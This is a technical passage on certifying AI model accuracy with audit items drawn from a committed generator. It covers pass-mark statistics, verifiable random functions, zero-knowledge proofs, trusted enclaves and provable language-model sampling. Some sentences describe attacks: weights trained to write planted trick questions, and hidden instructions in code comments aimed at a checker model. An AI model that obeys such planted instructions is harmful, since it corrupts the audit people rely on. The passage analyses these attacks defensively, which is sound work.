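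The auditor can allow for repeated attempts by dividing the risk among them. Keeping the total risk at 1% over 20 attempts means giving each attempt 0.05%, which raises d from 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points for 10,000 items. If the number of attempts isn't known in advance, the auditor can give attempt number j a risk of 1%/(j(j + 1)). These risks add up to at most 1%, and d is only 2.2 points on the tenth attempt.

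An owner with several finished models can also commit to all of them before one shared test. The guarantee that Couteau and colleagues prove for several scoring rules on one audit set applies here too, because each combination of model and scoring rule is another yes-or-no function of the item. Any model the owner commits to after seeing the items needs a new test.

Either method requires an accurate count of the owner's attempts. An owner who fails with one auditor can go to another without mentioning the first. A public register that lists every audit before it starts, like the one that would limit an auditor's redraws, could also list every attempt by the owner, and the certificate could state the number.

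The same effect appears when many owners each try once. Suppose 1,000 owners submit models for a 1,000-item test, and ten of the models have 97% true accuracy while the rest have 93%. The ten good models will almost certainly all pass. Each of the others has about a 0.6% chance of passing, so about six of them pass too, and more than a third of the certificates go to models below 95%. A 1% risk is the chance that a bad model passes, which is different from the chance that a certified model is bad.

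### How scores depend on the templates

The theorem covers only the model's average accuracy over the generator's distribution, which may differ from real use. Loans of $96,000 to $100,000 make up 5% of the loan generator's questions. A model that gets all of these wrong and everything else right has 95% true accuracy and passes about half the time. Couteau and colleagues note that to certify such a group, the auditor needs a correspondingly smaller tolerance unless the generator can produce items from that group directly. An auditor could commit to a second generator that produces only questions about large loans, with its own pass mark.

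Scores also vary from one draw to the next. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 grade-school mathematics problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, and drew 50 test sets from them. Google's Gemma2-9B model scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst, even though the reasoning steps were the same in every set.

A gap of that size is weaker evidence of fragile reasoning than it may seem. If a model had an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically be about 18 points apart. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines the benchmark with a statistical model that gives each original problem its own difficulty, and separates errors caused by larger numbers from failures of reasoning.

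*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) compared test sets of 100 GSM-Symbolic questions that used different numbers of templates. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.65 points with 100 templates, 3.88 with 50, 6.62 with 20 and 9.24 with 10. Templates explained about three quarters of the variance in success, so a model that solves one variant of a problem will usually solve the others.

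If a generator picks ten templates for the whole audit and fills in ten variants of each, the 100 items aren't independent and the theorem doesn't apply. Suppose a model has 85% true accuracy, the pass mark is 95%, and the standard deviations are those above. By a rough normal approximation, the model would pass about one audit in seven with ten templates and fewer than one in 10,000 with a hundred templates.

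The loan generator avoids this problem because it picks a template separately for each item, so its items are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Using the four templates in strict rotation would be slightly better, because an easy template could not come up too often by chance. Hoeffding's inequality would still apply, since the items would remain independent and need not be identically distributed.

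Neither design makes four templates representative of loan arithmetic in general. Suppose the four were drawn at random from all the loan problems an examiner might write, and templates again explained three quarters of the variance. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the auditor would learn about as much about other loan problems from 1,000 questions on those four templates as from five independent questions. Spreading the same 1,000 questions over 200 templates would raise the equivalent to 250.

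## Proving where the items came from without disclosing the seed

A score supports a claim about the generator's whole distribution only if the auditor computed the items from the committed generator and seed. Opening both commitments shows this, but it also reveals every item the auditor hasn't used yet. Cryptography and trusted hardware can prove the same thing while keeping the seed, and sometimes the generator, secret.

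### Why an auditor would keep the secrets

Suppose the auditor of the loan model derives 1,500 questions from s and tests the model on the first 1,000. The other 500 could replace questions whose answer keys turn out to be wrong, under a rule fixed beforehand. The auditor could also use them in an appeal, or to check a year later that the lender still runs a model as good as the certified one. If the auditor reveals s, the lender can prepare for all 500.

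The auditor may also want to use G on the next lender, especially if it took months to write. But G becomes less secret with every audit, even if the auditor never opens it, because the owner sees 1,000 examples of its output. An owner sees all four loan templates after about eight questions on average. If G had 1,000 equally likely templates, one test would show the owner about 632 of them, and owners can pool what they have seen.

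The auditor can also send the items with a proof of their origin that keeps the seed s secret. The owner can then reject hand-picked questions before running the model, instead of discovering them after the verdict.

### Verifiable random functions

A verifiable random function, or VRF, is a PRF with a public key. The holder of the secret key can compute the output for any input, along with a short proof that anyone can check against the public key. Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Salil Vadhan introduced the idea in 1999. Three properties define it:

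- **Provability:** a checker accepts every output and proof that the key holder computes honestly.
- **Uniqueness:** for a given public key and input, nobody can get a checker to accept two different outputs.
- **Pseudorandomness:** an output looks random to anyone who has neither the secret key nor the proof for that output, even after seeing outputs and proofs for many other inputs.

In an audit, the secret key takes the place of s and the public key takes the place of the commitment to s:

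1. The auditor publishes the public key and G, and names a beacon round. The owner commits to the model.
2. The beacon emits R. The auditor computes r_i as the VRF's output on (audit identifier, R, i), and item i as G(r_i).
3. The auditor sends each item with the proof for r_i.
4. The checker verifies the proof against the public key, runs G on r_i and compares the result with the item.

Uniqueness stops the auditor from preparing two versions of question 17 and sending the more convenient one. Pseudorandomness keeps the 500 reserve questions hidden even after the auditor publishes proofs for the other 1,000.

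*Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)* (RFC 9381), by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, gives exact procedures for two such functions. One uses points on an elliptic curve, which can be added together. The secret key is a number x, and the public key is Y = x·B, which means x copies of a fixed public point B added together. Computing Y from x is easy, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover x from Y.

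To evaluate the function, the key holder hashes the input to a curve point H, computes Γ = x·H, and hashes Γ to get the output. The proof has to show that Y = x·B and Γ = x·H for the same x. The key holder picks a secret number t, computes c as a hash of Y, H, Γ, t·B and t·H, and sets z = t + c·x. The proof consists of Γ, c and z.

The checker computes z·B − c·Y, which equals t·B because the terms with x cancel. Likewise, z·H − c·Γ equals t·H. The checker hashes these values and accepts if the result is c. If the key holder had used a different multiplier for Γ, the hash would almost certainly not match. On a common curve the proof takes 80 bytes, so proofs for 1,000 items take 80 kilobytes.

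The other function in the specification uses RSA and guarantees uniqueness only if the key holder generated the key properly. An auditor with a malformed key might be able to prove two different outputs for one input. Goldberg and colleagues forbid using the function where the key holder might cheat this way, so an auditor should use the curve version.

A verifiable random function (VRF) lets the auditor prove that the value r_i was derived correctly from the secret seed without disclosing the seed, but it doesn't prove that item i came from r_i. If the generator G is public, the checker can run G on r_i and compare the output with item i. If G is secret, the auditor must also prove that the committed generator turns r_i into item i.

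An auditor who doesn't mind exposing all the items of one audit can use the VRF once, to prove the audit's seed k, and then disclose k. Checkers then need only one 80-byte proof, but disclosing k also exposes any reserve items computed from it.

#### Keys chosen to cheat

As with an ordinary PRF, the pseudorandomness guarantee assumes an honestly chosen key, and a dishonest auditor could look for one with predictable outputs.

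In *On the (Un)biasability of Existing Verifiable Random Functions* (Financial Cryptography 2026), Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues call a VRF unbiasable if nobody can produce keys whose outputs on random inputs differ noticeably from those of honest keys. They studied VRFs in the standard model, where security proofs don't treat a hash function as truly random, and found that essentially none is unbiasable as designed.

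One attack works on a large family of VRFs. The secret key is a list of numbers a_0, a_1, …, a_n, and the input is a string of n bits. The output depends on the product of a_0 and every a_i where bit i of the input is 1. An honest key gives about 2^n different products. A cheating key holder picks one random number α and sets a_i = α^i. Multiplying powers of α adds their exponents, so the output depends only on the sum of the positions that hold a 1. For 256-bit inputs, that sum lies between 0 and 32,896, so there are at most 32,897 possible outputs.

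An auditor with such a key could list every possible value of r_i before the beacon emits R. They could then plant trick questions in G for 5% of these values, just as if they knew the seed, and about 5% of the real test would be trick questions.

This crude version is detectable because, if the inputs are random, about 120 pairs among 1,000 outputs would match, while honest outputs practically never repeat. But a cheater can use less regular exponents to avoid this. Carnemolla and colleagues prove, under a new assumption, that for the well-known Hohenberger-Waters VRF, no efficient extra check on keys and proofs can reliably stop a disguised attack without also rejecting almost all honest keys.

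They also repair a VRF that Dodis and Yampolskiy published in 2005. Its original security proof covers only a small set of inputs, so each key produces only a few of the possible outputs, and a cheater can guess an output by guessing the input. The repaired version accepts every integer modulo a large prime as input. For any key, each output then comes from exactly one input, so a random input gives a uniformly random output.

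The repair meets an intermediate standard, in which each key gets its own random inputs. Full unbiasability also covers the case where several keys get the same inputs. The two standards are equivalent when there is only one key, so the repair should be enough for an audit with a single registered key. However, Carnemolla and colleagues could prove pseudorandomness over the larger input set only in the generic group model, which assumes that attackers use only the group's basic operations.

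VRFs whose security proofs model a hash function as random are not vulnerable to these attacks. The curve-based VRF of Goldberg and colleagues has a similar protection against malicious keys, on two conditions. The first is that the input must include R, so that it is unpredictable when the auditor chooses the key. Otherwise the auditor could grind keys in private.

The checker also has to validate the public key. Otherwise, an auditor could register a degenerate key with x = 0, which gives the same Γ for every input. If the auditor used the VRF only to compute k, the seed would then be the same whatever the beacon emitted.

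### Zero-knowledge proofs of the whole derivation

*Verifiable Random Functions from Non-Interactive Witness-Indistinguishable Proofs* (Bitansky, 2017) describes a simple VRF that goes back to the 1999 paper. The key holder commits to a function drawn at random from a PRF family and gives a zero-knowledge proof that each output agrees with the commitment. The proofs need a public random string that everyone trusts.

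An auditor can extend the same method to the generator. The core claim is that item i = G(PRF_s(i)) for every i. With the audit identifier and beacon value included, the full statement has three parts:

- **Public inputs:** the commitments C_G to the generator, C_s to the seed and C_1 to C_n to the items, together with n, the audit identifier and R.
- **Secret inputs:** G, s, the items, and the salts that open all the commitments.
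- **Claim:** C_G opens to G, C_s opens to s, and for k = PRF_s(R), each C_i opens to G(PRF_k(audit identifier, i)).

The auditor sends the items and their salts to the owner, whose proof of the score refers to the same C_1 to C_n. By checking both proofs, a regulator can know that the committed model reached 95% on items from the committed generator and seed without seeing the model, the items, the generator or the seed.

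The same kind of proof can show that an inspector's spare draws came from the committed G.

#### Why the seed commitment has to come first

If an auditor's proof leaves out C_s, it shows only that some seed produces the items. *VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) explains why such a proof is worthless in a related setting, where servers add random noise to statistics to protect people's privacy. Almost any published result is possible under some noise, so proving that suitable secret values exist doesn't show that the server drew the noise from the right distribution.

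A short test has the same weakness. There are about 2^249 ordered lists of 17 loan questions and 2^256 seeds, so each list, even a hand-picked one, comes from about 130 seeds on average. "Some seed produces this list" is therefore true of almost any list. The auditor couldn't feasibly find such a seed for a hand-picked list, but the statement is true whether or not they know one.

Sun and He therefore require knowledge soundness: a prover can convince the checker only if it knows the secret inputs. This matters even when the statement includes C_s. Some commitment schemes hide the message so completely that every published value has an opening to every possible message. In these schemes an opening always exists, so a proof is informative only if it shows that the prover knows a particular one.

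Proving knowledge of a seed is not enough, because an auditor who tries many seeds and keeps a favorable one also knows that seed. The proof is convincing only if the auditor published C_s before R appeared. Sun and He likewise have each server commit to its seed before the verifier draws another. The server then runs a pseudorandom function on the sum of the two seeds.

#### Why the hash function drives the cost

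Many proof systems express a computation as a list of constraints on whole numbers modulo a large prime, with one multiplication per constraint. SHA-256 shifts and combines individual bits, so the proof has to treat every bit as a separate number. One 64-byte block takes about 27,000 constraints. Poseidon, a hash function designed for proofs, uses only addition and multiplication modulo the prime, and needs about 240 constraints for a similar amount of input.

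For each loan question, HMAC-SHA256 takes about two blocks, and committing to a 200-character question with its salt takes four more. For 1,000 questions, that is about 6,000 blocks, or 162 million constraints, compared with about 1.4 million constraints using Poseidon. A machine that proves 100,000 constraints per second would need about 27 minutes with SHA-256 and 14 seconds with Poseidon, plus the time for the generator's own arithmetic and text.

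Poseidon is much younger than SHA-256, and cryptographers have studied it less. Some newer proof systems also narrow the gap in proving work between the two by looking up the results of bit operations in tables. If the templates are public, the auditor can reduce that work further by committing to only the four numbers behind each question, since anyone can fill in the text.

Sun and He use a function that takes even fewer constraints to prove, the Legendre PRF. Its key s is a number modulo a large prime, and its bit at position j is 1 if s + j is a perfect square modulo that prime, and 0 otherwise. To prove a bit, the prover supplies a square root of s + j. If s + j has none, the prover supplies a square root of the product of s + j and a fixed non-square, which always exists. This takes three multiplications per bit. The loan generator reads about 34 bits per question, so it would need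 about 100 constraints instead of 54,000 for HMAC.

The Legendre PRF also lets the auditor combine s with the beacon value R more simply, by adding them, since a zero-knowledge proof never discloses the sum. The bit at position j under the key s + R is the bit at position R + j under s, so adding R only shifts the starting point. Two audits with different beacon values would read different stretches of one very long sequence, and a random R makes an overlap practically impossible. The drawback is that cryptographers have tested this function less than HMAC.

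Measured times for proofs of random sampling give some idea of how long a proof of the items' origin might take, though the system described here does not generate test questions. *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (Kwon, 2025) presents a system that proves an analyst drew a noisy median from the right probability distribution. It uses the Poseidon hash function and Groth16, a compact proof format. For datasets of up to 7,000 entries, it generates a proof in minutes and checks it in under a second.

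Sun and He report that an earlier system took more than 30 minutes for a single noisy number at a strong privacy setting. Their own proofs are 50 to about 4,000,000 times faster, with the largest gains at the strongest settings. How a designer writes the sampling step as constraints can therefore matter more than the speed of the computer.

Groth16 also needs a setup for each circuit, and anyone who keeps the secret random values from that setup can prove false statements. If the auditor ran the setup alone, everyone else would have to trust that the auditor had deleted those values. If several parties run it together, the proofs are sound as long as at least one of them deletes its share. Other proof systems avoid secret setups but usually have larger proofs.

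#### Proving ordinary programs

Few auditors want to rewrite a generator as a list of constraints. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, lets them write it in an ordinary programming language. RISC Zero and SP1 are two examples. It works in four steps:

1. A compiler turns the program into instructions for a simple processor.
2. The prover runs the program and records the processor's state after every instruction.
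3. The prover shows that each state follows from the one before, and that every read from memory returns the value last written there.
4. The checker verifies the proof against a hash of the program, the public inputs and the public outputs.

The prover's work grows with every instruction the program executes, while the checker's work barely grows. If a compiled loan generator took 20,000 instructions per question, the whole test would take 20 million, which would take 200 seconds to prove at 100,000 instructions per second. A standard Python interpreter executes tens of millions of instructions before it reaches the first line of a script. Large Python libraries such as Reasoning Gym would therefore be slow to prove unchanged, and the auditor would do better to rewrite the chosen tasks in a compiled language.

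The choice of hash function also affects the amount of proving work, because hashing one block with SHA-256 takes thousands of ordinary instructions. Some zkVMs reduce this work with special circuits for common hash functions.

A zkVM normally makes the program's hash public, and the checker must see the program to know what the hash stands for. To hide the generator G, the auditor can make the public program an interpreter that takes G and its salt as secret inputs, checks them against the commitment C_G, and then runs G.

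Interpreting G takes many more instructions than running it directly. The instruction count can also reveal something about G, so the auditor should pad every run to a fixed length. Despite the name, some zkVM proofs are short but not zero-knowledge, because developers built them to reduce computation on blockchains rather than to keep secrets. The auditor has to confirm that the chosen proof format hides its inputs.

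### Trusted hardware that reports which generator it ran

An enclave can replace the mathematical proof with a signed report. In *Attestable Audits*, the hardware signs a measurement, a hash of the firmware and software that the enclave started with. The enclave adds the audit result and hashes of the model, the audit code and the dataset to its report, then publishes the report in a public log.

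That design uses a fixed dataset, but it could be adapted to a committed generator:

1. The auditor publishes the enclave program's source code, and anyone can build it and compute its measurement.
2. The enclave starts, creates an encryption key and sends a signed report containing the measurement and the key.
3. The auditor checks the report and sends G, s and their salts, encrypted with that key.
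4. The enclave checks them against C_G and C_s, computes k from s and R, and generates the items.
5. It signs a report with both commitments, R and a hash of the items.

The enclave has to hash G itself, because the measurement covers only the software present at the start. If the program ran whatever the auditor uploaded without hashing it, the report would show only that an approved program had run some generator, not which one. The enclave should also run G in a sandbox without access to a clock or network, so that the items depend only on r_i.

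Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks for relying on such a report. The signature must trace back to the chip maker, the measurement must match a trusted reference, and the report must contain a fresh random value so that nobody can reuse an old one. Bicakci wants to hide a funding agency's scoring rules from applicants while proving which rules it used, much as an auditor would with G. He stresses that such a report doesn't show that an evaluation was fair or scientifically correct.

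In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) puts a signed session ticket containing a random value, the time, and limits on the session into the hardware report. An auditor could use a ticket that contains the audit's name, both commitments, and R.

Generating 1,000 loan questions in an enclave costs almost nothing, but running the model there is expensive. *Attestable Audits* tested a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, in an Amazon enclave without a graphics processor. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The paper reports an overhead of 21.7 times over graphics processors, but this excludes the cost of the enclave, which raises the ratio to about 48. According to the paper, enclaves that support graphics processors should reduce the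 overhead to about five times.

An auditor can avoid most of this overhead by using the enclave only to generate the items and letting the owner prove the score another way. But if the model and the generator run in the same enclave, the owner never sees the items, so the auditor could reuse them as long as the score and the enclave's other outputs reveal nothing about them.

Besides trusting the chip maker, the parties need hardware that resists attacks by whoever has physical access to it. An auditor who owns the machine has both that access and a motive to forge a report. If a cloud company runs the machine, the auditor has to worry that the company could extract s.

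Running the same step on chips from several makers lets each party rely on the maker it trusts. But *Attestable Audits* notes that this weakens secrecy, because one compromised chip is enough to leak the data. For an audit, using several makers gives stronger evidence of where the items came from but increases the risk of leaking the seed s.

#### Asking questions about a hidden generator

An enclave can also help check whether a hidden generator looks fair, which proofs handle badly. Rowstron puts a language model inside an enclave, where it can read private files and answer a checker's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error" only. The prototype answered questions about the code behind 21 published computer-science papers, such as whether the code implemented the system the paper described.

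A checker could ask similar questions about the generator G, such as whether any branch produces items on a topic outside the stated scope. Each answer reveals at most two bits, so 40 answers reveal at most 80 bits about G. That is too little to reconstruct a program of several kilobytes, though the total would grow over repeated sessions.

The auditor could try to manipulate the language model by hiding instructions in the comments of G. Rowstron doesn't claim to prevent this. The system keeps a chain of hashes over everything the model reads, so the owner of the files can't later deny what the files contained. But the owner keeps the private record, so a checker would need a court or a regulator to force its disclosure.

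### Choosing between the methods

The table assumes that the auditor fixed all keys and commitments before the beacon value appeared.

| Method | What stays secret, and from whom | Cost | What the parties have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRF | The secret key and unused items, from everyone but the auditor. G is public | About 80 bytes and a few curve operations per item | The curve's security, the hash function, and a valid public key |
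| Zero-knowledge proof | s, unused items and, if wanted, G, from everyone but the auditor. The owner sees the items used | From seconds to hours, depending on the generator and hash function. Checking is fast | The proof system, its setup if it has one, and the hash function |
| Trusted hardware | s, G and unused items, from the owner and the public. The owner need not see the test if the model runs in the same enclave | Very little for a simple generator, but a large overhead for running the model | The chip maker, the enclave program, and the hardware's resistance to attack |

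A VRF is the natural choice for the loan generator, whose templates become known within a few questions. Hiding G therefore achieves little, and the auditor mainly needs to protect the reserve items. A zero-knowledge proof may be worth the extra work for a generator with thousands of templates, particularly if the generator is a short compiled program.

The auditor could also combine the methods by sending the owner a hardware report with the items on the day of the test, then publishing a zero-knowledge proof of the same statement a few weeks later. The owner gets immediate evidence, and anyone who distrusts the chip maker can wait for the proof. Since the report and the proof refer to the same commitments, the auditor can't change the items in between.

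## Language models as committed generators

The loan generator's questions are stiff because they are worded from four fixed templates. An auditor who wants questions that sound like real customers could have a language model write them. The generator G is then the model together with a prompt, such as an instruction to write a customer's message asking about a monthly instalment.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It reads the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, uses a random number to select the next token, adds it to the text and repeats. If the random numbers come from the PRF, the seed determines the whole question, at least in principle.

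### How the seed picks each token

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving that a given model produced a given text, specifies an exact rule for selecting tokens. The token with the highest score gets a weight of 4,096. Every other token gets a smaller whole-number weight that depends on how far its score falls below the highest one and on the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less common. The rule places the weights end to end in vocabulary order, scales a 30-bit pseudorandom number u to the total weight Z as w = ⌊u·Z/2^30⌋, and picks the token whose interval contains w.

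Suppose the text so far is "I want to borrow money for a" and, for simplicity, only four tokens have nonzero weight.

| Token | Weight | Stretch |
|---|---|---|
| car | 4,096 | 0 to 4,095 |
| house | 2,048 | 4,096 to 6,143 |
| boat | 1,024 | 6,144 to 7,167 |
| wedding | 1,024 | 7,168 to 8,191 |

The total is 8,192. If u is 700,000,000, then w is 5,340 and the next token is "house". In an audit, u would be 30 bits of PRF_k(audit identifier, i, t), where k is the audit's seed, i is the item number and t is the position in the text.

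The order of the vocabulary matters for the same reason as the order in which the loan generator reads its bytes. Sorting the tokens differently leaves every probability unchanged but produces different text from the same seed. Rounding also affects the text, because Solberg's rule gives a weight of zero to any token less than about 1/8,192 as likely as the top token, so that token can never appear.

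### What the auditor has to commit to

| Part | What the auditor could do if the commitment left it out |
|---|---|
| Weights, in the exact file and number format | Swap in a version trained to write harder questions |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | Split the same prompt differently, which changes every score |
| Prompt, including any hidden instructions and sample questions | Ask for trickier questions |
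| Decoding settings: temperature, cut-offs, maximum length and stop tokens | Cut a question off before its last sentence |
| Sampling seed and the rule that turns it into tokens | Pick different tokens with the same probabilities |
| Precision, rounding and software versions, and the hardware if results depend on it | Run several setups and keep the most convenient text |

A hash of the weights is therefore not enough on its own. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, list what a model registry must also fix, including the tokenizer revision, the decoding policy and the version of the software that runs the model. Solberg has the publisher release a second hash covering every constant outside the weights.

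An auditor who uses a commercial model through its provider's interface can't make this commitment, because only the provider has the weights. The provider could also switch to a cheaper model or a less precise number format without telling anyone.

A dishonest auditor can also hide questions more easily in weights than in code. An outsider who reads the loan generator would notice a stored list of trick questions, but nobody can read a list out of billions of weights. An auditor could train a model to write hand-picked questions whenever it is given an innocent-looking prompt. The simplest protection is to use a well-known public model released before anyone planned the audit, so that the auditor supplies only the prompt, which is short enough for an inspector to read.

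### Why a second run can give different text

Computers usually run language models with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. Each addition rounds its result, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6.

A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of parallel workers, and the order of addition can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the server processes together. The resulting tiny differences can move the edge of a token's stretch. If one machine ends the stretch for "house" at 75% of the total and another ends it at 74.99%, a draw of 74.995% gives "house" on the first and "boat" on the second, and every later token then follows a different text.

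Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025) argue in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* that a model's output can be replayed exactly if the seed, software and hardware are all identical. A checker can then give the model the prompt and the first part of an answer and compare the continuation with the original.

In their test with Llama 3, an open model from Meta, generating 792 tokens took 32.13 seconds, and checking the last 50 took 2.59 seconds. When they generated text on one type of Nvidia processor and checked it on another, the check failed. They assume that identical machines agree and don't report how often repeated runs matched.

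Lim and Yong ran the same input three times in each of ten sessions on one graphics processor and compared the second and third outputs with the first. Of the 20 comparisons, 16 matched token for token. They attribute the differences to the order of floating-point operations but haven't found the responsible step. Identical hardware and software may therefore not reproduce an output exactly unless the software also fixes the order of its operations.

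At that rate, a checker who regenerated an honest auditor's 1,000 questions would find about 200 mismatches. An auditor who had replaced 51 questions by hand could blame the resulting mismatches on rounding.

### Bounding the deviation instead

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, call exact reproduction infeasible and measure how far a run strays from an ideal one. They want to catch providers that secretly serve a cheaper model or charge for tokens they never generated. The method works as follows:

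1. The provider commits to a high-precision reference version of its model.
2. While answering a request, it records the scores behind each token choice and commits to them.
3. An auditor who has posed as an ordinary user asks for a proof.
4. The provider runs the reference model on the same text, forcing it to follow the tokens that the original run chose, and proves how far apart the two sets of scores are at each position.

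Step 4 forces the same tokens so that one borderline choice doesn't make the rest of the comparison meaningless. The distance is the statistical distance between the two probability distributions for the next token. For Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, this distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of positions when the provider ran the model as promised, at 1.7% when the provider used 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, and at 11% when the provider substituted the 8-billion-parameter version.

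Guo and colleagues flag a response if too many positions exceed a threshold. This test flagged only 1.3% to 10.3% of responses from the 8-bit versions, but an auditor who checks thousands of responses will still catch a provider that cheats regularly. Guo and colleagues estimate that the test would flag fewer than one honest response in 100,000. They tested only a few thousand responses, so they used a statistical model of rare events to make this estimate.

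The disagreement with Chong and colleagues is partly about the conditions under which the model runs. Exact replay is plausible on a controlled machine, but less so on a commercial service, which uses many kinds of hardware and constantly changes how it groups requests. An auditor generating test questions can choose the controlled machine.

A bound on the deviation is also much weaker evidence for a test than for a commercial service. Guo and colleagues assume a provider that wants to save money or overcharge, but an auditor who wants to rig a test would willingly use more computing time to gain a little control over the wording. If the check ignores distances below 0.1, the auditor can move almost 10% of the probability from one token to another at any position, which is enough to change the chosen token at one position in ten or more. A 150-token question would then have about 15 such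 positions and more than 30,000 possible versions, and the auditor could pick the one most likely to make the owner's model fail. Someone who examined all the distances, not just those above the threshold, might notice if the auditor did this often.

A simpler option for auditors who can't reproduce a run exactly is to generate 100,000 questions once, commit to the finished text with a Merkle root, and use a later beacon value to choose 1,000 of them. Nobody then has to rerun the model to check the draw. The auditor could still rig the pool, but would have to plant about 5,100 questions to get 51 into the test on average. Hand-written questions would tend to stand out, because the committed model would give their wording a very low probability. Questions that the auditor had steered within the tolerance would be harder to spot.

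### Exact arithmetic

Solberg avoids rounding differences by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Its definition fixes every rounding step, so the same weights, prompt and seed give the same text on any machine that follows it. This version is slightly less accurate. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open Alibaba model with about 32 billion parameters, its most likely next token matched the ordinary 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions. The mismatch matters only if it makes the questions noticeably worse. It does not weaken the evidence of where they came from, because the auditor commits to the whole-number version.

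A checker with a suitable graphics processor can then regenerate the questions directly. Solberg's software generates about 430 tokens per second when it handles 32 requests together, so 1,000 questions of 150 tokens would take about six minutes, plus the time to read the prompts.

#### Proofs of a model's output

Sable also produces a proof for checkers who can't run the model. The proof covers every token, the sampling decisions and the stopping rule. If it didn't cover the stopping rule, a question cut off before "over 4 years" would still pass as genuine output.

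On one GPU, proving Qwen2.5-32B's computation on a 4,096-token sequence took 92.5 seconds, and proving a batch of four took 253 seconds. The single-sequence proof is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one CPU core. If short questions required the same proving time and proof size per token as the four-sequence batch, proving 1,000 questions of 400 tokens each, including the prompt, would take about 1.7 hours and produce about 6 GB of proofs.

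Sable computes the sampling seed by hashing the weight commitment, the prompt, the decoding settings and a nonce. The client supplies the nonce, a fresh random value, so that the server can't try different nonces until it gets a favorable seed. In an audit, the auditor runs the model, so the nonce has to come from elsewhere.

Using a beacon value alone as the nonce would again expose the questions, because Sable's verifier recomputes the seed from the nonce and other information it holds. The auditor could instead use a verifiable random function's output r_i as the nonce for question i, and send each question with the proof for r_i and the Sable proof. No published system seems to combine a verifiable random function with Sable.

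Sable doesn't hide the weights. Each proof discloses a few values computed from them, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover all the weights. This is not a problem for an auditor who uses a public model. But the verifier also needs the prompt, and an owner who gets the prompt before committing to a model can use it to generate unlimited practice questions.

Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. It can prove output from Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, but doesn't check random sampling. By default, each proof covers only the highest-scoring token.

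*Seal, Then Sample* reduces the work of proving a run by proving only part of it. The operator divides the run into chunks and commits to the values passed between them. A challenge then selects some chunks at random, and the operator proves those along with the first and last. Like a test seed, the challenge must come from an outside source after the operator has made the commitment.

For Llama-2-70B, Lim and Yong proved five of 163 chunks in 1,259 seconds. Running the model in the required whole-number form had already taken 13.5 hours, even with room for only eight tokens. Lim and Yong do not claim that the proof hides the weights.

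Three of the five chunks were picked at random from 161, so a single false chunk would be caught with probability 3/161, or about 1.9%. An auditor who forged 51 questions, each with one false chunk and its own independent challenge, would have about a 62% chance of being caught. The system also supports only greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token. Each prompt therefore yields only one question, so the seed has to vary the prompt, for example by choosing the loan amount and the customer's situation.

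Song (2026) claims that *FlashProve-Next* goes further than any of these systems because its proofs cover random sampling and hide both the weights and the prompt while the model runs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The project is separate from Anthropic's FlashProve. The longest time Song reports for a complete model is 450 seconds, for the very small Qwen3-0.6B, and part of the argument that the proofs reveal nothing is still incomplete.

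| System | Reported scale | What the proof covers | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | Every token, including random sampling | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, about 111 tokens a second in 1,024-token windows | By default, one greedy token per proof | Yes |
| Seal, Then Sample | Llama-2-70B, 5 of 163 chunks in 1,259 seconds | Randomly chosen chunks of a greedy run | No such claim |
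| IMMACULATE | Llama 3 70B, 400 times as long as normal inference | Distance from a reference model | Yes, but the prototype relies on a trusted enclave |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B in 450 seconds | A sampled response | Claimed, with part of the argument open |

### When people edit the questions

A language model will sometimes write a question that makes no sense, and the auditor may want to fix it. But a checker who regenerates the question gets the original text and cannot tell whether the auditor changed it to repair it or to plant a trick.

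The best time to edit is before the commitment. The auditor can generate trial questions from throwaway seeds, improve the prompt until the results are good enough, and then commit. If the auditor edits a question after the draw, they should publish the original next to the edited version and give the reason for the change.

The owner and the public can then work out how much the edits could have affected the result. Suppose a model answers 960 of 1,000 questions correctly and the pass mark is 950. If the auditor edited eight questions, the model would have scored at least 952 on the originals, even if it had got all eight wrong, so it would have passed without the edits. If the auditor edited 20, the score on the originals could have been as low as 940, which is below the pass mark. The auditor can avoid this doubt by setting a limit on edits in advance.

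### When a second model filters the questions

Auditors can also use another model to discard bad questions. As in ordinary generators, this filtering can shift scores, so the commitment has to cover the filter model, its prompt, its settings and its rejection threshold. If the filter runs in floating point, a borderline question might pass on one machine and fail on another.

The auditor could limit the effect of a changed filter verdict by generating 1,500 numbered candidates, each from its own PRF output, filtering each one separately, and using the first 1,000 that pass. If one verdict changes on a rerun, the test loses or gains one question, and at most one other question moves in or out at the end.

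The auditor should also publish the rejected candidates after the test, with the filter's output for each, so that the owner can run the model on them. If the model gets 97% of the accepted questions right but all 500 of the rejected ones, the filter probably removed easy questions instead of broken ones, since the three-point gap is more than three standard errors.

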